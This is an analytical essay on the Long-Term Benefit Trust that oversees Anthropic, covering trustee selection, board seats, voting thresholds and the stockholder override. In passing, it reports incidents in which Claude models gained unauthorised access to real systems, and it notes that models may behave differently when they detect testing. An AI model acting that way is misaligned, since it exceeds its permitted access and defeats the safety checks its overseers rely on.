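The lawyers presented the duty to consult as a form of accountability that balances the trustees' independence. The accountability is to Anthropic, since the trustees must consider the views of its directors and chief executive. Consulting them makes practical sense because trustees depend on the company for information and will have to work with its leaders, who may also know things about a candidate that the trustees don't, such as unannounced business with a rival.

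Before the share offering, one of Anthropic's seven board seats belonged to a director elected by holders of preferred stock, loops noted, and Yasmin Razavi held it. If the trustees' duty to consult covers the whole board, as the lawyers' wording implies, then an investors' representative had a right to be heard on new trustees. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, were also on the board, as were the directors whom the trustees had elected. The trustees were therefore taking advice on new trustees partly from people they can remove.

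The published descriptions don't include any power for Anthropic to block a candidate, so the trustees could listen to the chief executive's objections and appoint the person anyway. In practice, an objection might be enough to prevent the appointment. Few trustees would want to begin a working relationship with a fight over a new member, and a candidate who learned that the chief executive was opposed might withdraw.

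The appointments so far don't show which account is right. Dario or Daniela Amodei publicly welcomed each of the four trustees who joined after 2023. In the statement Anthropic published, Fontaine recalled conversations with both of them and with the "LTBT team". A sensible candidate would want to meet the company's leaders before agreeing to help oversee them, so those conversations aren't evidence of a hidden veto. But the public sees only the successful candidates, so it wouldn't know if management had objected to someone and the trustees had dropped the idea.

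Before the agreement became public, loops pointed out that it might contain further rules on selecting trustees. Such rules could give Anthropic a veto without using that word, by requiring the board's "consent" or "approval" or by setting a qualification that Anthropic gets to interpret. Anyone reading the agreement should also check whether consultation has a time limit, because without one the company could delay an appointment by being slow to give its views.

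### From AI safety towards security, law and economics

In 2023 Anthropic listed the trustees' fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The S-1 lists the same four as the expertise Anthropic intends the trustees to have. When Christiano and Matheny left, the Trust lost the two people with the strongest backgrounds in AI risk, a loss AI Lab Watch was already worried about in 2024. The trustees then appointed a security expert, a lawyer, an economist and an astrophysicist. None of the four current trustees has built a career in AI safety.

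Christiano was the first Trust's only specialist in technical safety research, and three of the other four trustees led charities. The Trust has therefore gone from one such specialist to none, which is a smaller change than the list of new appointments might suggest. The change is still important because the remaining trustees can't ask a specialist colleague whether a technical explanation makes sense.

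Anthropic defends the change by arguing that advanced AI will affect far more than technology. When Cuéllar joined, Shah told Anthropic that AI was altering the balance of power between nations and that the Trust needed leaders who understood this. Bernanke brought knowledge of how economies respond to shocks. The argument fits the trustees' job fairly well. They elect directors and don't test models, so experience in running institutions and judging people may be more useful to them than experience in training neural networks. Fontaine is also better placed than most AI researchers to assess the risk that a government will steal Anthropic's models.

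Recruiting trustees from outside AI safety could also make the Trust more independent, because the field is small and many of its senior people have worked with Anthropic's founders or hope to work with its staff. Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, does not depend on that field. However, Anthropic said that he would contribute to its economic research as well as serve on the Trust. A trustee who helps with the company's research will learn more about the company, but may find it harder to criticise work he took part in.

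The case against the change starts from the catastrophic risks the Trust is meant to guard against. If executives reported that a new model had passed every test for sabotage, a safety researcher would ask whether the model could tell it was being tested, and how it behaved when it couldn't. A trustee without that background might accept the result, or not know which answers to follow-up questions should cause concern. Even an honest trustee with no financial interests could still depend on management to explain what the evidence means.

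The trustees' technical knowledge already matters in practice. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The trustees at the time were Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar and Bernanke. Cuéllar, who had co-led California's working group on advanced AI models, had the most relevant experience, but he left the Trust to join Anthropic the next month. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Outside reviewers can supply much of the technical knowledge that the trustees lack, but somebody still has to decide whether the reviewers had enough access and whether the company responded adequately.

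Stubbs partly fills the gap. According to Kahn, he has written about the difficulty of reproducing AI-assisted research when models give different answers to the same question, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence. As an experimental physicist, he knows how measurements can mislead, which is useful for judging safety tests even if the particular ways AI models can defeat a test are new to him. But a week after the appointment, Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

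That description seems right for the present membership, and the rules may help explain it. Safety researchers often work for AI companies or own shares in them, and governments want to hire those who don't, as Christiano's departure shows. The trustees could fill the vacant fifth place with a safety researcher. They could also hire technical staff who work for the Trust and whom Anthropic can't dismiss. The "LTBT team" that Fontaine mentioned may include such people, but Anthropic's notice doesn't identify the team's members or their employer.

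## Checking what the power to elect directors amounts to

The trustees have often had less power over Anthropic's board in practice than on paper, because they filled their seats slowly and then lost one of the directors they had elected.

### From one of five seats to four of seven

Under the original terms, the number of directors the Trust could elect to the five-seat board was due to rise from one to three by 2027 at the latest, and fundraising could bring the dates forward. AI Lab Watch quoted a 2024 press report that the Trust could elect two directors from July 2024 and three from November 2024. The November date was more than two years before the deadline, so a fundraising milestone probably brought it forward.

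Three Trust seats on a five-seat board would have left only two for the other three directors, who were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi. Either one of them would have had to leave, or the trustees would have had to elect one. Enlarging the board to seven removed that problem, because the Trust now has the right to fill four seats, which leaves three. Its share is 57% instead of 60%, but its majority is one seat either way.

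An older version of the certificate of incorporation made a one-seat majority less useful. According to loops, some decisions, listed in a private agreement, needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the investors' director. Three of five directors is 60% and four of seven is 57%, so Trust-elected directors could not have reached the threshold without someone else's vote. loops didn't find this rule in the September 2026 certificate, but thought the investors' rights agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers. Rijo lists an agreement of that name among the S-1's exhibits, so anyone can now check. Investors often lose such rights when a company lists its shares.

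Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Trust's Class T share, which carries the right to elect a majority of the board, has no expiry date. But Anthropic wrote in the S-1 that the Class T directors will be a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. That phrase refers to seats, including empty ones, so the statement would be accurate even if the Trust had elected nobody.

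### The directors the Trust has elected

| Seat | When the Trust could fill it | Who filled it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2023 | Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, May 2024 | At least eight months after Anthropic announced the Trust |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, May 2025 | About 10 months |
| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell, former White House official, February 2026 | About 15 months |
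| Fourth | Date not established | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis, April 2026 | Not established |
| Kreps's former seat | May 2026 | Still empty on 7 October 2026 | More than four months by then |

When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it didn't say who had elected him, and loops worked out by elimination that it must have been the Trust. Anthropic's notice about Narasimhan supports this. In it, Anthropic named seven directors and said that those appointed by the Trust were now a majority, which takes at least four. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan are three of them. Razavi or one of the Amodeis could be the fourth, but on loops's reading of the certificate, stockholders fill those three seats, which leaves Liddell. The inference is strong, and the final prospectus should confirm it, because US securities rules require companies to disclose any arrangement under which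 someone became a director.

If the schedule in the press report held, the Trust was entitled to a majority of the board for 17 months before it had one. The majority lasted 38 days, from 14 April 2026 until Kreps resigned on 22 May. Even well-informed observers lost track of this. In October, six months after Anthropic announced the majority, Kahn described the Trust as having the right to elect a growing share of the board and "eventually a majority".

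The trustees fill these seats, so most of the responsibility for the delays is probably theirs. They were short of members themselves for much of this time, which probably added to the delays. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trustees must consult the company on "certain key matters", but named only one, the appointment of new trustees. If the election of directors is another, consulting management may have caused some of the delay.

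The trustees may have left a seat unfilled because they preferred to wait for a strong candidate, not because they are passive. A director chosen in a hurry could do more harm than a vacancy. But waiting is easier to justify for a single minority seat than for the seat that decides who has a majority.

### How one vacancy removes the majority

Kreps's resignation left six directors. The Trust had elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, and stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi. The certificate then in force, loops found, let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

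Suppose management asked the board to approve a deal giving another company a copy of a powerful model, and the three Trust-elected directors voted against it while the other three voted for it. Normally the tie would defeat the deal. With the tie-break, Dario Amodei could vote for the deal as a director and then decide the tie in its favour. The Trust's side would in effect lose four votes to three, even though the Trust had the right to elect most of the board.

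Suppose that the Trust-elected directors proposed delaying a model's release by three months, and the vote was again three to three. The motion would fail even without a tie-break. A tie therefore defeats the Trust-elected directors whenever they want the board to do something. With the tie-break, they also lose ties when they want the board to refuse a proposal.

The exception for conflicts of interest would stop a chief executive from breaking a tied vote on his own dismissal, but a tied motion to dismiss him would fail anyway. The three Trust-elected directors could win by three votes to two only if he took no part. Delaware's default rule requires a majority of the directors present, so if he stayed in the room and abstained, three votes out of six would not be enough.

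The vacancy also affects whether the Trust-elected directors can hold a board meeting without the others. Under Delaware's default rule, a quorum is a majority of the board's total seats, or four of seven, so four Trust-elected directors could meet on their own but three could not. Anthropic's bylaws may set a different quorum.

Filling the seat would solve most of this, but the Trust-elected directors would still outnumber the others by only four to three. They would need all four votes to win a contested vote against the other three. They would tie if one of them were absent and lose if one voted with the other side.

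No source consulted here names a successor to Kreps. The Reuters account of the S-1, carried by KSL on 27 October, mentioned only Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan among the directors in the Trust's seats. The list of directors in the final prospectus would show whether anyone had joined them by the time of the share sale.

It also isn't established whether the chief executive's tie-break survived the sale. loops was describing the September certificate and expected Anthropic to amend it again before listing. Anthropic doesn't mention a tie-break on the S-1's cover, but that page deals with how stockholders vote, not how directors do. The charters and bylaws attached as Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5 still need to be checked.

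### From a trustee's concern to a decision about a model

Popular AI describes how trustees can affect a new model: they choose most of the directors, the directors supervise management, and the executives and staff decide how to build and release Claude. The trustees don't approve or reject models themselves. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic described the Trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", which is fair only if the check includes the directors, executives and staff in between.

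If Anthropic planned to release a model in three weeks and the trustees thought its safety tests were inadequate, they could tell the chief executive. Kahn reports that the trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks. If the chief executive disagreed, the trustees could take their concern to the directors they elected. Those directors could ask the board to require more tests, and a majority of the board could order the chief executive to wait and dismiss him if he refused.

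The directors elected by the Trust don't have to follow the trustees' instructions. A director owes legal duties to the company and all its stockholders, not only to the stockholder who elected them, and in a public benefit corporation must also weigh the public purpose. A director who simply carried out the trustees' instructions would be failing to exercise their own judgement. When Narasimhan joined, Shah, the Trust's chair, similarly described the Trust's role as appointing directors who will balance the company's commitments to stockholders and to its mission.

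The Trust's lawyers gave trustees and directors nearly the same goal. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must also make sure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. A trustee and a director would therefore rarely disagree about the company's purpose. They would more often disagree about whether a particular test was good enough or a particular delay was justified, and on those questions the director has the vote and probably more information.

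The trustees' main sanction is to replace the director, and that possibility gives the director a reason to listen. But replacement is slow compared with the decisions it is meant to influence. The trustees took about ten months to fill their second seat and fifteen to fill their third, while the imagined release is three weeks away. They could act much faster if they kept a list of people who had already agreed to serve.

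Removing a director without a replacement ready would leave the trustees worse off. If they dismissed one of their three directors for siding with management, the other two would face three opponents, and management wouldn't need the tie-break. So the trustees' threat to remove someone is weakest when they are already short of directors.

Later changes to the board could weaken the Trust's power further. KSL reports that once most of the co-founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms. Delaware law allows stockholders to remove directors of such a board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the certificate provides otherwise. If the new terms applied to Trust-elected directors without an exception, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace one who had done nothing wrong.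 Anthropic wrote in the S-1 that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors, so anyone checking the certificate should look for exceptions to that authority.

A board can also fail to control its chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, but pressure from employees and investors led to his reinstatement. The directors elected by Anthropic's Trust would face similar pressure if they tried to dismiss the chief executive, and they would also need a board majority, which they lacked for most of 2026.

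Company policy gives the trustees some influence beyond electing directors. Anthropic has consulted them about changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models, and has sent them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. This lets them learn of a problem while there is still time to act, but it doesn't give them a vote on the release, and the board can rewrite the policy.

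### Notice, information and the reported power to block decisions

According to loops, Anthropic must tell the Trust in advance about actions such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Either transfer could put powerful AI under someone else's control. Neither example clearly covers an ordinary public release.

On 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic published the S-1, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trust had broader powers. According to the German version in Bilanz, the Trust has the authority to fill the board and block important decisions.

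The published terms don't support a general veto. Anthropic wrote in the S-1 that Class T stock has no vote on matters submitted to stockholders generally, except for electing and removing directors. Anthropic may have caused some confusion in 2023 by calling the notice rights "protective provisions". In venture capital, that term usually means a company needs investors' consent before taking certain steps, but Anthropic used it for a duty to give notice.

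The Journal's statement is still partly right, because the Trust has a say over some changes to its own stock. As loops found, converting Class T shares into ordinary ones requires the Trust's consent as well as large majorities of other stockholders. Delaware law also generally gives a class of stock a separate vote on charter amendments that would damage its rights. Other documents may contain ways around the trustees' consent, but under the certificate the trustees can refuse it.

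The Trust-elected directors can also block decisions if they have a majority and vote together. Under Delaware law, the board must approve a merger or an ordinary charter amendment before stockholders vote on it, so four directors could stop either one even if stockholders wanted it. The law doesn't require board approval for a model release, so executives can go ahead unless the board has reserved the decision for itself or votes to intervene. This indirect veto is therefore stronger over the company's structure than over its products, although Anthropic's own example of the Trust's purpose was making sure that leaders check models for catastrophic risks.

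| Decision | What the trustees can do themselves | What a united majority of Trust-elected directors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Converting Class T stock into ordinary stock | Refuse consent | Not needed while the trustees refuse |
| Merging with another company | Object after receiving notice, if the notice terms cover it | Refuse to approve it |
| Transferring a highly capable model | Object after receiving notice | Order management not to do it |
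| Releasing a model to the public | Advise against it | Order management to wait |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Ask directors to do it | Dismiss him |

Information rights help the trustees decide when to object. Morley and colleagues named two grounds on which Anthropic may refuse a request for information, customer confidentiality and unreasonable expense. They introduced these with the word "such", so there may be others.

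How much these grounds matter depends on the request. If the trustees asked for conversations in which customers had tried to misuse Claude, Anthropic could cite customer confidentiality, though that would be a weaker reason for refusing a summary without names. If they asked Anthropic to repeat a set of safety tests, it could object to the cost only if the expense were clearly unreasonable and plainly greater than the benefit to the Trust. A company with Anthropic's resources should rarely be able to meet that standard. The lawyers didn't explain who settles a dispute or how quickly, and information can be of little use to the trustees if it arrives after the release.

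Directors have a stronger right to information than the trustees do. Delaware law lets a director inspect a company's records for any purpose reasonably related to their role, and a court can enforce that right. A Trust-elected director could therefore obtain documents that Anthropic had refused to give the trustees, but might not be free to pass them on, because directors owe the company confidentiality. Now that the shares trade publicly, Anthropic also has to consider the rules on inside information whenever it shares something that could move the price. Clear terms for sharing safety information would help the trustees more than a broad right to request it.

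### Why Anthropic counts as a controlled company

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, treats a company as "controlled" when one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power for electing directors. That holder is usually a founder, a family or a parent company. KSL reports that at Anthropic it is the Trust, because the Trust's one share elects most of the board.

Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from its requirements for a majority of independent directors and for independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay, but they still need an independent audit committee. The reasoning is that a controlling stockholder can protect its own interests by choosing the board, so the exchange has less need to protect them. This makes less sense for the Trust than for a family with billions of dollars in the company, because the trustees are supposed to have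 no money at stake and are there to protect the public.

Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating and corporate governance committee. Amodei, who chairs the board, could not sit on a fully independent committee because she is also the company's president. Oddly, an outside body's power over the board allows Anthropic to give one of its executives a role that Nasdaq would normally reserve for independent directors.

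The harm to the Trust may be small, since the trustees elect their own directors and don't need the committee's nominations. The committee's influence over the other three seats also matters less, because the founders' votes will usually decide those elections. But nominating committees may suggest candidates to anyone with a seat to fill, and they often recommend who should sit on the board's other committees. If Anthropic's committee makes those recommendations, an executive will help decide which directors examine the company's safety work. The committee's charter would show whether she has that role.

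The exemption is optional, so the board could still choose a fully independent committee. Hastings, as lead independent director, is the natural person to propose one. A lead independent director usually runs the meetings that executives don't attend, which is especially useful when an executive chairs the board.

### The safety and risk committee

Neither of the safety and risk committee's two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, is an AI specialist. Anthropic credits Narasimhan with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, so he has long experience with products that can't be sold until a public regulator, which can refuse approval, has reviewed the evidence. But at Anthropic, he may himself be the closest thing the board has to a reviewer. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors before he worked in the White House, and he is better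 prepared to judge how an organisation manages risk than whether a technical test was sound.

Time is another constraint. Narasimhan runs one of the world's largest drug companies, and few directors with a full-time job elsewhere can follow a fast-moving research programme closely. The committee could make up for this with its own technical advisers, as long as management didn't choose them.

The committee's powers depend on what the board has delegated to it. Delaware law lets a board give a committee much of its authority, so Anthropic's directors could allow this one to hold back a release until it was satisfied with the tests. They could instead limit it to reading reports and making recommendations. Press accounts name the committee's members but don't describe its powers. Nasdaq doesn't require a committee of this kind, so unless Anthropic's own documents protect it, a majority of the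 board could change its members or abolish it.

The difference matters more while a Trust seat is empty. With the board split three to three, Trust-elected directors need a vote from the other side to pass a motion to delay a model, but they hold every vote on the committee. If the board has given the committee authority to stop a release, Narasimhan and Liddell could do so together without a majority of the full board. If the committee can only make recommendations, they could fail on a tied board vote.

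## Who could change the Trust without the trustees' consent before the share offering

The trustees' power to elect directors came from documents that other people could rewrite. Morley and colleagues described three ways to materially change the Trust or its rights. The trustees could agree on a change with Anthropic's stockholders. They could agree on one with the directors, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Or a supermajority of stockholders, a set share of the votes above one half, could make the change alone. Only this third way would override the trustees, because the other two required their consent.

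The lawyers didn't explain why trustees and directors lost the power to amend the Trust together. The likely reason is that trustees who had chosen most of the directors would have been on both sides of the agreement. They could, for example, have given themselves ten-year terms and asked the directors they had chosen to approve. The rule took effect in November 2024, when the trustees became able to elect a majority of the board, although they didn't elect one until April 2026. For the 17 months in between, the trustees couldn't amend the Trust with the board even though they had chosen only a minority of it.

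Morley and colleagues also wrote that the trust agreement, the certificate of incorporation and the main contracts between Anthropic and the Trust all used the same amendment processes. Otherwise, someone who lacked the votes to change one document might have been able to get the same result by changing another. Their account also suggests that the voting thresholds in the certificate, which outsiders have read, matched those in the trust agreement, which stayed private until October 2026.

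### Why Anthropic wanted an override

In 2023 Anthropic said the Trust had to withstand attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but also had to be adjustable, because new structures rarely work perfectly the first time. Anthropic expected to make most adjustments with the trustees' agreement, and kept the stockholder override as a "failsafe".

Someone other than the trustees needs the power to change the Trust, because the trustees choose their own successors and have no beneficiaries to answer to. If three of the five came under a rival's influence, or stopped electing directors, somebody would have to be able to step in. Even the Trust's best-known critic, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, accepted that another group might need power over the Trust in case it collapsed or acted illegitimately. It is harder to see why that group should be the stockholders, whose returns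 the trustees are supposed to weigh against the public's interests. Anthropic could have required a court or some other outside body to agree as well.

Anthropic also decided that the required supermajority should grow over time, because it expected to need fewer changes as it learned from experience and expected the consequences of its technology to become more serious.

But fundraising, rather than experience with the Trust, triggered the increase in the threshold. A comment under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the definition of the "Final Phase-In Date", when the Trust would gain the right to elect a majority of the board. It was 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The date fell in November 2024, so the board must have made that finding around March 2024. The higher threshold applied a year after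 the phase-in date, from November 2025. By then the trustees had elected two directors and had never had a majority, so Anthropic had little experience of a fully powered Trust. The early fundraising still helped the trustees, because the higher threshold would otherwise not have applied until May 2028.

### The argument that the Trust might be powerless

When Stein-Perlman published his critique on AI Lab Watch on 27 May 2024, Anthropic had said only that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could override the trustees. He argued that nobody could assess this power without knowing how large those supermajorities were. A small number of investors, perhaps including Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to form one. Stockholders might not even need to use the power, because trustees who knew about it could avoid provoking them.

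Stein-Perlman also took Anthropic's silence about the thresholds as a sign that they were embarrassing, since he could think of no other serious downside to publishing them. This was the weakest part of his argument, because private companies rarely publish their governance contracts, whether the terms are good or bad. The thresholds in the certificate also weren't secret, since anyone could order a copy from Delaware, as he did about two weeks later. He found no major problems in it and called that "a small positive update".

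Some readers objected to the word "powerless". One compared the trustees to a US president, whom nobody would call powerless just because Congress can override a veto. Another replied that the veto gives a president little power when the opposing party has a large enough and disciplined enough majority. The second reader had the stronger argument, because you can learn very little from the size of a voting threshold without knowing who holds the votes.

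Ozzie Gooen, replying to AI Lab Watch, argued that few boards work well and that outsiders struggle to tell which ones do, so people should assume a governance structure is mediocre until they see a good deal of evidence otherwise. That is a reasonable starting point, but it applies to almost any company and doesn't help determine whether this override was easy to use.

### The thresholds in the certificate

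The certificate of incorporation defined a "Transfer Approval Threshold", which *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes in full. Stockholders could meet it either by a vote of all the counted shares or by separate votes in three groups.

| Period | Share of all counted votes | Or approval by all three groups | Could trustees and directors amend together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until November 2024 | 75% | More than half of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | Yes |
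| November 2024 to November 2025 | 75% | The same | No |
| From November 2025 | 85% | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock | No |

Preferred stock is what investors usually receive when they put money into a private company, while founders and employees usually hold common stock.

The count left out non-voting preferred stock and the Trust's own Class T stock. The founders' shares counted towards the 75% or 85%, and the founders also had a group vote of their own. Summaries that mention only the rise from 75% to 85% therefore omit the other way of reaching the threshold.

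The March 2025 version of the certificate had the same figures. It is less certain that they lasted until the share offering. In describing the version Anthropic adopted in September 2026, loops mentioned a supermajority of several classes of stock but gave no percentages.

The group vote was much easier to win than you would expect from the word "supermajority", especially at first. The table below shows how the rule works, using invented holdings in a company with 100 counted votes.

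| Group | Votes held | Votes needed before November 2025 | Votes needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' voting common stock | 20 | More than 10 | 15 |
| Other voting common stock, such as employees' | 20 | None | None |
| Series A preferred stock | 4 | More than 2 | 2 |
| Other voting preferred stock | 56 | More than 28 | 42 |
| Total | 100 | Just over 40 | 59 |

Before November 2025, holders of just over 40% of the votes in this company could have reached the threshold if they were spread across the right groups. Afterwards they would have needed 59%, still well short of 85%. Employees who owned a fifth of the votes would have had no say. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's talk of supermajorities was "odd and misleading" if it referred to these terms, and described the threshold as fairly low until November 2025.

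A change to the certificate's terms on the Trust also needed the approval of at least 75% of the board. On a full board of five, that meant four directors, so two Trust-elected directors could block a change. But the trustees elected their first director, Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and their second, Reed Hastings, in May 2025. Four directors were in office during the year between. If the 75% was based on directors in office rather than total seats, the other three could have approved a change over Kreps's objection. A full board of seven needs six votes, so any two directors can again block a change.

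### How many votes it took to block a change

Under the 85% rule, holders of more than 15% of the counted votes could prevent the others from reaching the threshold, compared with more than 25% under the earlier 75% rule. The percentages applied to all outstanding voting shares, not just votes cast, so ignoring the request had the same effect as refusing it. If holders of 10% of the votes never replied, opposition from slightly more than 5% would have been enough under the 85% rule.

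Non-voting shares change this calculation and undermine the part of the 2024 critique that concerned Amazon and Google. By late 2025 it was public knowledge that neither company held voting shares, and Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that the holders of its non-voting Class N stock are mainly strategic business partners. However much they invested, these holders could not help others reach 85% or stop them from reaching it. They may have had influence as suppliers of money and computing power, but the thresholds did not limit that kind of influence.

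Leaving out non-voting shares also gives the other shareholders a larger share of the vote. Suppose Amazon held the full 12% its agreement allows, and every other share carried one vote. The counted votes would then represent 88% of the company, so holders of just over 13.2% of all shares could block the 85% vote, compared with just over 15% if Amazon's shares counted. Excluding Google's non-voting shares would lower that threshold further.

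Blocking the 85% vote wasn't enough to prevent an override, because stockholders could use the group vote instead. To block the group vote, opponents needed to hold more than a quarter of the founders' stock, more than half of the Series A stock or more than a quarter of the other voting preferred stock. In the invented company, the employees' 20 votes would block the 85% vote but not the group vote.

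Anthropic has seven co-founders. If they held equal amounts of stock, any two of them could have blocked the group vote after November 2025, while before then it would have taken four. But two founders would hold only about 6 of the 100 votes in the example, so the holders of the other 94 could still pass the change by override. All seven together would hold 20 votes, enough to block both the group vote and an override.

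The Series A investors had unusual influence for the size of their investment. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021, the year of its Series A, according to a list in the comments under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The list's investors for that year include Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded work on AI risk, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. That sum is a tiny fraction of the billions Anthropic raised later, but the holders of slightly more than half of the Series A stock could stop the group vote. Anthropic had written the idea for the Trust into the Series A documents, so it may have given those investors a separate vote to keep its promise to them. This protection depended on who held the shares, since an investor could sell to someone who cared less about the Trust.

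The certificate took its definition of "Founders" from the private voting agreement, so anyone able to amend that definition could have changed whose votes counted in the founders' group. Shares that a founder gave to a charity would still count towards the 85%, but under that definition they might no longer count as founders' stock, even if Dario Amodei could vote them by proxy.

Anthropic could also weaken a blocking minority by issuing new voting shares to people who supported a change. If opponents held 20 of 100 votes, issuing 34 new votes to supporters would reduce the opponents' share to 14.9%. The new shares would make up about a quarter of the total, but *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that the Trust was entitled to five days' notice only when Anthropic sold or transferred stock with at least half of the voting power. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a limit of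 2%, though he said he didn't know how costly that would be for the company. Every ordinary funding round would probably have required notice under that limit. According to loops, a simple majority of the board could issue stock that the certificate had already authorised, so the trustees' best defence was a majority of directors willing to refuse, which they had for only 38 days.

### Whether founders and investors would have acted together

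These rules protected the trustees well against outside investors acting alone, so the 2024 critique was too pessimistic on this point. Investors couldn't win the group vote without most of the founders' stock, and they couldn't reach 85% if founders with more than 15% of the votes refused.

The rules gave the trustees much less protection in a dispute with the founders, which is the kind of conflict the Trust exists for. Suppose the trustees thought a new model was dangerous and pressed their directors to delay it for six months. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run the company, might consider the delay a serious mistake, and many investors would dislike it because it cost them money. The founders' veto would then not help the trustees, because the founders would be voting for the override. The trustees would have to rely on Series A investors, or on enough of the later ones, to refuse.

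For this reason the critique's point about unused threats has held up better than its point about Amazon and Google. Knowing that the founders could join with most investors to take away the Trust's powers may be enough to influence a trustee, even one who thinks this is unlikely to happen. There is no public sign that anyone proposed an override before the share offering, but that doesn't show the threat had no effect, because the public record would look the same if the trustees had deliberately avoided provoking one.

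The more carrying out the threat would have hurt Anthropic, the less it would have restrained the trustees. Anthropic had promoted the Trust for years as evidence that it took safety seriously, so abolishing it during an argument about a dangerous model would have damaged the company's reputation with staff, customers and governments. The founders also designed the Trust and chose to give up some of their own control to it. These are good reasons to think they would have hesitated to abolish it, but trustees who depend on the founders' judgement and restraint are not fully independent of them.

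In later comments under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he now tentatively considered the threshold "super reasonable". He had tried to work out who held how many voting shares, but gave up on a full answer because only some Series C shares carried votes and he couldn't tell which investors held them. His change of mind is therefore weak evidence of the actual balance of votes. By then he was more worried that the trustees hadn't replaced Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano. He asked Anthropic to announce major changes to the Trust promptly, and to publish the trust agreement or at least let an outsider he trusted read it in confidence and report any serious concerns.

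### Whether the override was in the certificate or the trust agreement

In October 2026, loops read the September certificate and concluded that it gave other stockholders no way to override the Trust. Even converting Class T stock into ordinary stock needed the Trust's consent. On this reading, any power to dismantle the Trust without the trustees' consent had to be in the trust agreement.

That seems to conflict with Stein-Perlman's account, in which stockholders who reached the threshold and had 75% of the board could amend the Trust's terms. But he noted the same difficulty in a footnote to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. On one reading of the certificate, the Class T stock would last until the Trust chose to convert it, and Anthropic couldn't disempower the Trust while that stock existed. He thought this "seems crazy" and suspected he had misunderstood the document.

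The other stockholders probably could not take away the Trust's power to elect directors without the Trust's approval, whatever percentage they reached, because Delaware law gives a class of stock a separate vote on charter amendments that harm it. The certificate's threshold then looks like an additional requirement. Its name refers to approving a transfer, which suggests that one purpose was to stop trustees from giving up the Class T stock without broad support from stockholders.

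A merger could have bypassed the Trust's vote. Delaware courts have held that a class's right to vote on charter amendments doesn't automatically extend to a merger with the same effect, so careful drafters mention mergers explicitly. Stein-Perlman thought the certificate's protections for Class T stock seemed good, but said he lacked the background to judge whether they were complete. Any merger would have needed the board's approval, which Trust-elected directors could not have blocked alone before April 2026.

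The trustees' protection in the certificate may also matter less than it appears to. The certificate required consent from the Trust as a stockholder, and the trust agreement determines who gives that consent. If a supermajority of stockholders could amend the agreement, they might proceed as follows:

1. They change the agreement so that they can replace the trustees, or so that the Trust must agree to convert its stock.
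2. The new or newly bound trustees give the Trust's consent.
3. The stockholders provide the approval that the certificate requires, and the Class T stock becomes ordinary stock.

This would have followed the certificate's rules without the original trustees ever agreeing to anything. The most important open question about the period before the share offering is whether the agreement allowed it. Anthropic and its lawyers both wrote that stockholders could change the Trust itself without the trustees' consent, which suggests that the agreement did allow it in some form. The agreement might have limited those changes, for example by protecting the trustees' right to finish their terms.

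Whether the override is in the certificate or the trust agreement also affects how much the trustees' directors could do to stop it. Changes to the certificate required the approval of 75% of the board, but *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* pointed out that this rule didn't necessarily apply to changes to the trust agreement. The lawyers' description of a change by stockholders alone includes no role for directors. One commenter wondered how stockholders could call a vote once the Trust had a majority on the board. Under Delaware law, stockholders can usually act by signing written consents without a meeting unless the certificate forbids it, so a board friendly to the Trust might have been unable to delay an override by refusing to schedule a meeting.

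Readers looking for these terms in the trust agreement attached to the S-1 should first check its date and amendment history, because a version prepared for the public company may not contain the rules that applied before the offering.

### Who can enforce the trust agreement

Stein-Perlman also worried about the clause that lets Anthropic, and stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, enforce the Trust. He thought it sounded like a straightforward way for the company or its investors to subvert the Trust, perhaps without the votes for an override.

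He later withdrew much of this concern. In comments under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he said an independent person had told him such clauses were normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He hadn't verified this and remained somewhat suspicious.

The reply is right about the law. Under Delaware's statute, a purpose trust is expected to name an enforcer, because otherwise nobody would have a clear right to sue trustees who sold their votes or ignored the Trust's purpose. But an enforcer can only hold trustees to the existing terms, which stockholders can replace by amending the agreement.

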